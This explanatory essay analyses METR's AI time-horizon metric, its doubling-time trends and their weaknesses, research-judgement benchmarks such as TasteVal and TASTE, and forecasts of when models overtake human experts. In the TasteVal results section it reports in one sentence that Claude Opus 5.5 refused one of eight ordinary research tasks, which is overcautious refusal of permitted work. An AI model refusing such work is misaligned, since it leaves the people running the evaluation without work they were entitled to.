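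The horizon is also not the task length at which experts start to outperform a model. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or 51%. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at eight-hour tasks may therefore be no less reliable than the people whose working times were used to measure those tasks. To find out who is ahead, an evaluator would also have to plot the experts' success rate against task length, and give experts and models the same limits. METR's chart shows only the models' success rates, so it is not enough by itself to date the end of the experts' lead.

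The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't require dealing with colleagues. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment kept changing. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, although they improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so an eight-hour horizon on its software tasks does not mean that a model can do a day's work in any job.

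### How fast the horizon has grown

To find a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date).

The horizon h doubles each time log₂ h rises by one, so the doubling time is 1/b. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Over that period the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

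The researchers trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's time horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happened to contain easy ones would raise every model's horizon, shifting the whole line up without making it steeper.

The January 2026 revision tested this reasoning. For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organisation added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which left 228. The number estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to a new software framework, which affected the results much less. The doubling times are in days:

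| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting those models. In the other rows, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between these two models, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the revised ones. The new tasks changed the slope less than they changed some individual horizons, such as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which fell by 57%.

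The table also shows that the choice of starting year matters more than the choice of tasks. On the revised tasks, a doubling takes 196 days if the line starts in 2019 and 89 if it starts in 2024. Progress may have sped up, but METR had few models to fit in the most recent period, so adding one more can change the line a lot.

Models had nearly saturated the revised suite by the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains how this affects the estimates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly all the available tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. In May, METR added an early version of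 Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. It also added more open-ended work, including tests of judgement, on which models did worse. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

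Both articles say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 study reported seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later found for models released since 2023. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, while one of 3.6 months multiplies it by ten.

However, the new rate is not evidence of a further acceleration since January. It is equivalent to a doubling time of about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days of the earlier version. A horizon of one working week is also within the interval that METR had already given for Opus 4.6. The longer tasks should make strong models' horizons easier to measure, because strong models can fail at them.

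### Whose working time

All these horizons depend on the people METR timed. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. But they were new to each task, much like a freelancer or a new employee. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert who does it regularly.

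Kwa and colleagues used a small set of real issues from METR's code to measure how unfamiliarity with the code affects the time people take. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix the issues. The agents performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers'. This makes sense, since agents also start without knowing the code.

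If the same ratio applied to a model with a 40-hour horizon, its horizon in maintainers' time would be between two and eight hours. The ratio is based on too few issues to be used as a conversion rate, and many of METR's tasks are self-contained and have no maintainer. Still, a company that wants to know whether an agent can do its maintainers' work should expect a much shorter horizon than the published one.

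Failed attempts create an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful times, so people who find a task hard are more likely to be left out. Suppose two of four experts finish a task, in 2 and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after eight. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the two successes, three hours, although the median time for all four would have been more than six. Some failures are less informative, since a wrong answer submitted after 20 minutes reveals little about how long a right one would take.

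In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included, which raised them by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A larger risk is that METR's experts were all unusually fast or slow. If they differed from typical experts by as much as individual experts differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and a true horizon of 40 hours could appear as anything from 17 to 92 hours.

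The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of these checks, since an error that scales all the human times equally doesn't affect the slope of the line. If all the human times are twice too long, all the horizons are also twice too long, and each log₂ h is too high by exactly one.

Errors that vary with task length do change the slope. This seems to have happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues whose human times are estimates. The estimates for the easiest issues were too low compared with the time contractors needed. This lowered the horizons of weak models, which made progress look faster and probably helps to explain a doubling time of only about 70 days. For models from the same period, the doubling time on METR's own tasks was 143 days.

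ErnestScribbler could not test for another error of this kind. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Outsiders could check this only if METR released more data.

### When nobody times the experts

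The longest tasks are the hardest to time, because few people will spend several days on a test and some who do will fail. In the 2025 study, researchers estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks (12%) instead of measuring them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the share in the revised suite is 29%. Among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured times for only five. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend largely on experts' estimates of how long people would take.

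These guesses can also affect the trend. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are 32 months and 6.5 doublings apart, which is a doubling every 4.9 months. If overestimates had doubled Opus 4.5's horizon but left GPT-4's correct, there would have been only 5.5 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. The difference would hardly matter to a company planning a few months ahead, but forecasts based on the two rates move further apart every year.

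WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, is the extreme case, because language models estimated all its human times. One task is to train a program to tell which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of points. The benchmark's creator could not afford to pay people to attempt the tasks, so four language models predicted how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores. Their predictions sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Based on these predictions, GPT-4 has a horizon of 24 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 38 hours, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months.

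The creator also predicted the times for three of the tasks, before seeing the models' answers. These predictions were about a third as long as the models' for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. Adjusting all the times to match the creator's predictions cut the horizons by a factor of three to eight, bringing them close to METR's, and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The doubling time changed because the largest corrections were to the highest scores, which mainly the newest models reach. Three tasks and one person's judgement are a weak basis for a correction, but they give an idea of how far off the uncorrected times might be.

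WeirdML is better evidence about the trend than about any model's horizon, and even the trend can be interpreted in different ways. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics, but not on a later version of WeirdML. That version had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed an acceleration. Or AI companies may have put less effort into training models for tasks like these, where the models can't use external tools.

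The benchmark also shows that tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for a model. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the creator counted only the high scores than when the creator counted only the low ones. A person might spend a day writing routine code for one task and a day looking for a single clever idea for another. The routine code would probably be much easier for a model.

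### Equal multiples of time and equal gains in ability

A rise from 3 minutes to 30 on METR's chart represents a smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two take up the same space on its logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a task's difficulty for a model hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Below and above that range, it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time.

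They used item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students. In simplified form, their equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t),

where α is a model's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. If *f* is a straight line, this is METR's curve, except that all the models share one β. Nguyen and Fithian instead let *f* bend to fit the data, as long as it never falls. Their fuller version also allows for differences between tasks of the same length, for similarities within families of tasks, and for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

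Where *f* is nearly flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. To take an invented figure, suppose difficulty rises only a tenth as fast between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere. A model would then need about the same extra ability to move its horizon from 2 minutes to 30 as from 60 minutes to 79. Within the flat range, the time a task takes people is also a poor predictor of whether a model will complete it.

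To check that the bend was not just a better fit to old data, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. On average, their predictions beat those of the straight-line version on all 12 measures. For most individual models, the advantage was too small to be sure of. The average advantage came mainly from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

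The flat range may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon moved so much when METR changed its tasks. If a 4-minute task is about as hard for a model as a 15-minute one, small changes in the results can shift the 50% point a long way. The flatness could come from the particular tasks METR chose, and may not hold for 2-to-30-minute work in general. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed a sudden change in success rates between the tasks of under a minute and the longer ones from HCAST.

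The correction makes little difference for recent models, because their horizons are well above 30 minutes, where the curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' abilities (α) and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. They suggest that METR may have been measuring ability and labeling it, somewhat misleadingly, in minutes and hours.

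Their analysis assumes, among other things, that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound, both of which METR's other critics dispute. The link between human time and difficulty is also weaker in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that a later study found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of jobs. For such work, a horizon would be a poor summary of what a model can do.

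Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of ability, whereas one extra degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating. On this view, nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially, since a different scale would change the shape of the curve. That is a good reason not to call one model "twice as capable" as another because its horizon is twice as long. The objection matters less for predicting when models will complete 40-hour tasks, which doesn't require a scale of ability.

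Even that question becomes harder to answer if the link between time and difficulty changes again beyond the range METR has tested. The longest tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data take about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer ones should follow the same line. If difficulty levels off again above 40 hours, a modest improvement could extend a model's horizon from one week to several. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could stay near a week even as models improve a great deal.

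## Comparing research judgement separately from coding

An agent may get better research results than an expert only because it writes code faster. Suppose one in five of the expert's ideas works, compared with one in ten of the agent's. If the expert can program and run one experiment a day and the agent can run four, the agent finds 0.4 improvements a day and the expert 0.2. But if each has only enough GPU time for one experiment a day, the agent finds 0.1 improvements a day, half as many as the expert.

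GPU time is often scarce in machine learning research, and agents now write much of the code, so choosing experiments well can matter more than programming them quickly. Researchers call this judgement "research taste". *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure it in language models, treats it as a multiplier on computing power, because someone who chooses better experiments learns more from the same amount of computing.

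RE-Bench can't isolate research judgement, because each contestant both designs and programs the experiments. In October 2026, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published *TasteVal*, a test that does. It measures how well a person or model designs experiments and interprets the results on a problem someone else has chosen.

### The same coder for everyone

The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words but never writes their code. A coding agent called the Coder, which runs Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Every Researcher uses the same Coder, which isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. The Coder must not make research decisions, so if a description lacks an important detail, it reports what is missing instead of filling it in. Two monitoring models enforce this separation. One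 rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and the other checks that the Coder's reports contain no research advice.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that the solutions don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. They describe a similar task that they left out. The Researcher receives about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Chinese to 12 million in Zulu, and selects 500 million on which to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average error in predicting new text, weighted equally across languages. The Researcher must decide, for example, how many times to repeat the scarce Zulu text. After each attempt, the Researcher sees a score on one set of texts, but a hidden score on another set determines the result.

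Each run is limited to 40 GPU hours and 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40, so a Researcher can think for hours between experiments without using up GPU time.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The comparison favours the experts because their baseline is the best attempt at each task, out of three on average, while each of the 20 models is scored on its average over six runs per task.

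### From scores to GPU hours

The *compute multiplier* compares how much GPU time the two sides need for the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach the score / model's GPU hours to reach it.

The score used is the lower of the two final scores. The side that finished with it counts as having used its whole budget, while the other side counts only the hours it took to reach that score. If an expert finishes lower after 40 hours and the model first reached the expert's score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. If the model finishes lower after 40 hours, with a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn combine these ratios with a geometric mean, so 2x on one task and 0.5x on another average to 1x.

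The rule can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in the multiplier. Suppose both sides stop improving after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2x if its final score is very slightly higher, and 20/40 = 0.5x if it is very slightly lower. Averaging over tasks and runs smooths out some of these jumps, but there are only eight tasks.

A model also gets no credit for how far it goes beyond the experts' best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline. The best model's figure is thus partly indirect. Comparing every model directly with the experts hardly changed the trend.

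### How the models did

The table shows some of the results. Models with a reasoning setting ran at their highest level, except GPT-5.2, which ran one step lower. A final score of 0 corresponds to a deliberately weak solution, and 1 corresponds to the best expert's result.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
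| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, while the intervals for the next three models include 1. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from task to task. They don't include the uncertainty in the experts' results. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier on the other seven was still 2.25.

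The cost difference is much larger. Including GPU time and the Coder's fees, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, about 32 times as much. Most of the expert cost is salary, since the median expert worked 67 hours. More thinking also helps a model. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the highest, so whether it is behind the experts or slightly ahead of them depends on the setting.

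People may have found the arrangement harder to work with than the models did. The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and had nearly six rejected, mostly for vagueness, whereas Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and had about one rejected every two runs. Rejections used no GPU time and became rarer as the experts got used to the system. To test whether the split held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do its own coding. It did about three times as many training runs but ended with almost the same multiplier, 0.80x. A similar check on people, who are used to handling their own code and data, would be more informative.

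The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. However, the experts showed no advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify the official submissions, and it found no newly invented component in either the models' or the experts' work. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods.

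### Why the two measures grow at different speeds

Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can be true because research on a fixed problem gets harder as it goes on. In this invented example, an expert improves quickly at first and slowly later, and four models finish with the scores that the expert reached along the way:

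| Model's final score | Expert's GPU hours to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.125x |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.25x |
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.5x |
| 1.00 | 40 | 1x |

Each row doubles the multiplier, but the score gain needed to do so shrinks from 50% to 20% to 11%. If scores grew by a steady 11% a quarter, the first doubling would take almost a year, the second would take about five months and the third would take three months. The multiplier would seem to accelerate even though the models were improving at a constant rate.

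Something like this probably accounts for part of the change in December 2025. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold and the final score threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold but the score only 1.6-fold. When Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the first part of each run, when progress is faster, the two trends moved closer together. With five GPU hours, final scores doubled every 10.5 months, and the multiplier doubled more slowly than it did with 40. But some of the improvement is specific to long runs. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after 30 GPU hours in only 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1.

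The final score shows more directly who is ahead, because it compares the results each side got from the same GPU budget. It is a poor measure of how large the lead is, because its value depends on which weak solution counts as zero. If every task had started from a solution halfway to the expert's, a score of 1.14 would become (1.14 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.28 without any change in the work. The compute multiplier avoids this problem and is more useful to a company with too few GPUs. When the two sides are close, the two measures can give different answers about who is ahead. Opus 4.8 is behind the experts on one and level with them on the other, partly because the measures average the runs differently.

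### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 study, by Kinniment and colleagues, gave a less favourable picture of models' judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

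The result for test design is hard to interpret. METR also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can presumably clear the bar without being useful to METR. Many of the ideas of METR's own staff may not be useful either, so usefulness alone doesn't show how models compare with experts. METR would have to score designs by people and models together, without knowing who wrote which, to show how far behind the models are.

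Still, Opus 5.5 led the experts in *TasteVal* and was only borderline here, so the difference must come from the tasks or the judging. A third study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), shares features with both. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and counted the one experienced researchers preferred as correct. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done little better than chance.

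The human figure of 77%, however, comes from scores that the researchers revised after discussing their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss anything, and that people agreed more often than chance only after their discussion. The reply conceded both points. A single researcher deciding without discussion might therefore not beat the model.

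| Test | Feedback during the work | What decides the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | A score after each attempted solution | A scoring program | Best model ahead of the experts |
| *TASTE* | None | Researchers' preferences | People ahead |
| METR, designing tests | No automatic score | METR's researchers | No design useful to METR |
| METR, philosophical arguments | No automatic score | Probably human judgement | People ahead |

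### Fast feedback, easy checking and human judges

Unlike a model that scores a philosophical argument, a Researcher in *TasteVal* can recover from a bad idea by trying another. Opus 5.5 ran about 23 experiments in 40 GPU hours, so it usually learned within two GPU hours whether an idea had worked. Scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes.

The models may succeed more by reacting to results than by predicting them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier experiments from the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from assuming that each score will equal the last one and the minimum error that random variation allows. Their error has been falling by about an eighth of that gap per year, which is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months. The experts made no such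 predictions, so they may have relied on trial and error just as much.

Easy checking also helps models during training. AI companies can train a model on millions of problems if a program can mark the answers, and Epoch AI suggests that this is why progress has sped up in programming and mathematics. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. If this explanation is right, models would do worse on METR's tasks even if a human expert gave them quick feedback as they worked.

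The judges could also account for some of the difference. A scoring program rewards any method that works, but researchers may mark down an unfamiliar proposal that would have succeeded. They may also be right to reject one that sounds good but would fail. *TASTE* can't distinguish these cases, because its answer key records which proposals researchers preferred, not the results of carrying them out.

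The tasks also call for different kinds of judgement. In *TasteVal* the problem is fixed, while someone designing a useful test of AI has to decide what is worth measuring. Even with identical feedback and judges, a model could be better than experts at judgement on a fixed problem and worse at deciding what to measure.

### How to separate the explanations

Jaffe and Sherburn ran part of the necessary experiment. On four of their tasks, they replaced the scoring rule with a vaguer description of the goal and withheld all scores until the end. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. Both models usually built their own tests to replace the missing scores. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data were often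 poor predictors of the real score.

Without clear feedback, these models therefore seem to need about twice as much GPU time, though with four tasks neither fall was statistically significant. This doesn't show that experts would beat the models without feedback, because the experts who set the baseline had seen their scores and might also have needed twice as much GPU time without them.

A fuller test would give experts and models three versions of each task:

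- The Researcher knows the scoring rule and sees a score after every attempt.
- The Researcher knows the rule, but each score arrives ten GPU hours late.
- The Researcher gets a vague goal and no scores.

Each expert would see only one version of a task. Other researchers would rank the submissions before seeing the final scores and without knowing who had produced them.

If the models' lead disappeared when scores arrived late, fast feedback would be the main explanation. If it remained despite the delay but disappeared when the goal was vague, the models would depend on a clear target. If their work scored well but the researchers ranked it low, the problem would be the judges. If the models kept their lead throughout, METR's tasks probably require an ability that *TasteVal* does not measure, such as choosing what to work on. Evaluators could test that by letting each Researcher choose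 one of several problems before starting, with the expected gain from each unknown to both sides.

Eight tasks would not be enough. For Opus 5.0, the score without feedback was between 19% and 104% of the normal one (95% interval), which implies a standard deviation between tasks of about 0.87 on a natural-log scale. Suppose that losing the scores halves the models' efficiency and leaves the experts' unchanged, a difference of ln 2, or 0.69. If the experts' results vary as much as the models', an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% threshold requires roughly

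n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.87 / 0.69]² ≈ 25 tasks.

Comparing just the first and last versions, with one expert for each, would take 50 expert runs and cost about $456,000 at *TasteVal*'s average cost per run. Six runs per version with Opus 5.5 would add about $85,000. The comparison would probably need more experts, because one person's result is noisier than the average of six runs.

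## Estimating how long the lead will last

Faisal's account of METR's November 2026 update gives a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. We can use these figures to estimate roughly when models will finish tasks that take human experts a month.

### A simple projection

Suppose the best model's 50% time horizon is *h* hours and doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it will be h × 2^(t/D). It reaches a task of *L* hours when h × 2^(t/D) = L, and solving for *t* gives

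t = D × log₂(L / h).

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a working week is 40, so the horizon has to double about 2.06 times to grow from a week to a month. That takes 7.4 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 14.4 months if it doubles every seven months, the rate reported in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Counting from METR's update on November 20, 2026, models would complete half of month-long tasks by July 2027 at the faster rate and by early 2028 at the slower one.

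Many users need better odds than that. On METR's logistic curve, requiring a success rate *p* shortens the horizon by ln(p / (1 − p)) / β doublings, where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fuller formula is

t = D × [log₂(L / h) + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β].

With *p* at 80% and β at 0.6, the added term is 1.386 / 0.6, or about 2.3 doublings. The wait becomes about 16 months at the faster rate (until March 2028) and about 31 months at the slower one (until June 2029). Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% adds slightly more time than raising the task length from a week to a month.

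To estimate when experts will lose their lead, *p* should be the experts' own success rate on tasks of that length, assuming one attempt each. In METR's 2025 study, people succeeded in 51% of their attempts at the longer tasks. That rate favours the earlier dates, but those people were new to the work, and few of the tasks took even one full day. An expert who does such projects for a living would presumably finish more than half of them.

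The trend line is also based on models' release dates, so if the model with the 40-hour horizon came out two months before METR published its measurement, all four dates should be two months earlier.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the 16-month estimate (80% success, a 3.6-month doubling time) and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Months until models finish the task |
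|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 89 days; 7 months | 13; 31 |
| Current horizon | 92 hours; 17 hours | 11; 20 |
| β | 0.69; 0.54 | 15; 17 |
| Required success rate | 50%; 99% | 7; 35 |
| Task length | 40 hours; 2,000 hours | 8; 29 |
| Maintainers' time instead of contractors' | 5 times shorter; 18 times shorter | 24; 31 |

The doubling time is the only input that scales the whole estimate, so if it is 10% too long, the estimate is also 10% too long, or 1.6 months here. If the current horizon is 10% too long, the estimate is off by only half a month, because it depends on the logarithm of the horizon. If the true horizon is 40 hours, an error of ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would give a value of 17 or 92 hours, and even that would move the date by only about four months either way.

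ErnestScribbler's checks barely changed the doubling time, so most of the uncertainty about it comes from which years of data to use and whether the future will resemble them.

Forecasters have to estimate the doubling time, but they choose the required success rate and which people to time, and these choices affect the result just as much. A company that wants agents to replace its own maintainers on month-long projects might have to wait two and a half years, while the same data give a wait of seven months for an outsider. The 99% figure is the least reliable in the table.

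Very long tasks might also be easier than the formula suggests. Cotra argues that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging job but can usually divide a year-long project into smaller pieces. If every long project were a collection of two-week (80-hour) tasks, agents that could do those tasks dependably could work on projects of any size. The formula implies that agents will reach 80% success on 80-hour tasks in about 12 months, compared with 29 months for an indivisible 2,000-hour task. Cotra doubts that splitting projects this way would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

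### How earlier projections fared

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. The long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours, but she predicted a longer one because progress might have sped up.

Five weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was half the forecast, but ten months remained, and the model had completed 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

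The measurement that prompted this revision was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was near the low end, Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5 and the January forecast was still reasonable, but if it was near the high end, the model had already passed the forecast. In November METR reported about 40 hours, which is at the upper edge of Cotra's January range and far below the March guess. The revision may therefore have been too large, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had by then added open-ended tasks that are harder for models.

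METR's January update gave three doubling times, depending on the starting year, and each implies a prediction. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours. A year later, the best horizon should have been

- 19 hours, with the 196-day doubling time fitted to models since 2019;
- 37 hours, with the 131 days fitted to models since 2023;
- 92 hours, with the 89 days fitted to models since 2024.

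The middle line came closest. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) finds almost the same rate, 129 days, for the period since 2023. One year is a short test and a working week is a loose measurement, but the result suggests a reason to distrust both extremes. The longest record included years when progress was slower, and the shortest contained too few models.

Anthropic's hiring test gives a more practical record. The original version lasted nearly a year and a half, and its replacement lasted about six months. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the next problem before Anthropic could use it on candidates. The model still failed only on the strange puzzles that followed, as of when Tristan Hume described them.

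These shrinking lifetimes are not clear evidence of acceleration. The second version started where Opus 4 had begun to struggle, so its L / h was smaller, and a test with a smaller L / h lasts for fewer doublings even if *D* stays the same.

### Past crossings in games

Machines have already passed people in several bounded tasks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a review of such cases, gives the dates for limit poker and image classification.

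| Contest | Amateur level or similar | Champion level or similar | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967, Mac Hack VI enters tournaments | 1997, Deep Blue beats the world champion | 30 |
| Go | About 2010, programs match good amateurs | 2016, AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 6 |
| Limit poker | 1997, Loki plays better than average | 2015, Cepheus becomes practically unbeatable | 18 |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 2013, twice the human error rate | 2015, slightly below the human error rate | 2 |

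These lengths depend on which milestones mark the start and end of each period. Computers reached master level in chess in 1983, so the last stage, from master to champion, took 14 years. In limit poker, the program Polaris beat a team of six professionals about seven years before Cepheus solved the game, so experts had already lost their lead by then.

Progress in Go shows that extrapolation can be unreliable. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating a top professional without a handicap might take another ten years. It took less than two, because DeepMind combined neural networks with the existing search methods. Nobody could have predicted this jump by extending the older programs' ratings in a straight line.

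Each of the four contests measured one skill and had clearer goals than most work. In these contests, programs took anywhere from a couple of years to a generation to get from a decent amateur's level to the best expert's. Today's coding agents improve at many tasks at once, which chess programs never did, so the slower examples may be less relevant.

### The case for faster progress

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would complete 80% of month-long tasks in about 13 months instead of 16, and 80% of year-long tasks in 20 months instead of 29. Within the next year or so, continued acceleration therefore affects the estimate less than the choice between doubling times of 3.6 and seven months, though it matters much more for very long tasks.

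Epoch AI looked for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results and checking which best predicted the following six months. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well. If the two-line fit is right, the speed-up has already happened and forecasts can assume a constant doubling time, whereas under the accelerating curves the doubling time will keep shrinking. Epoch AI's data aren't enough to tell which is right.

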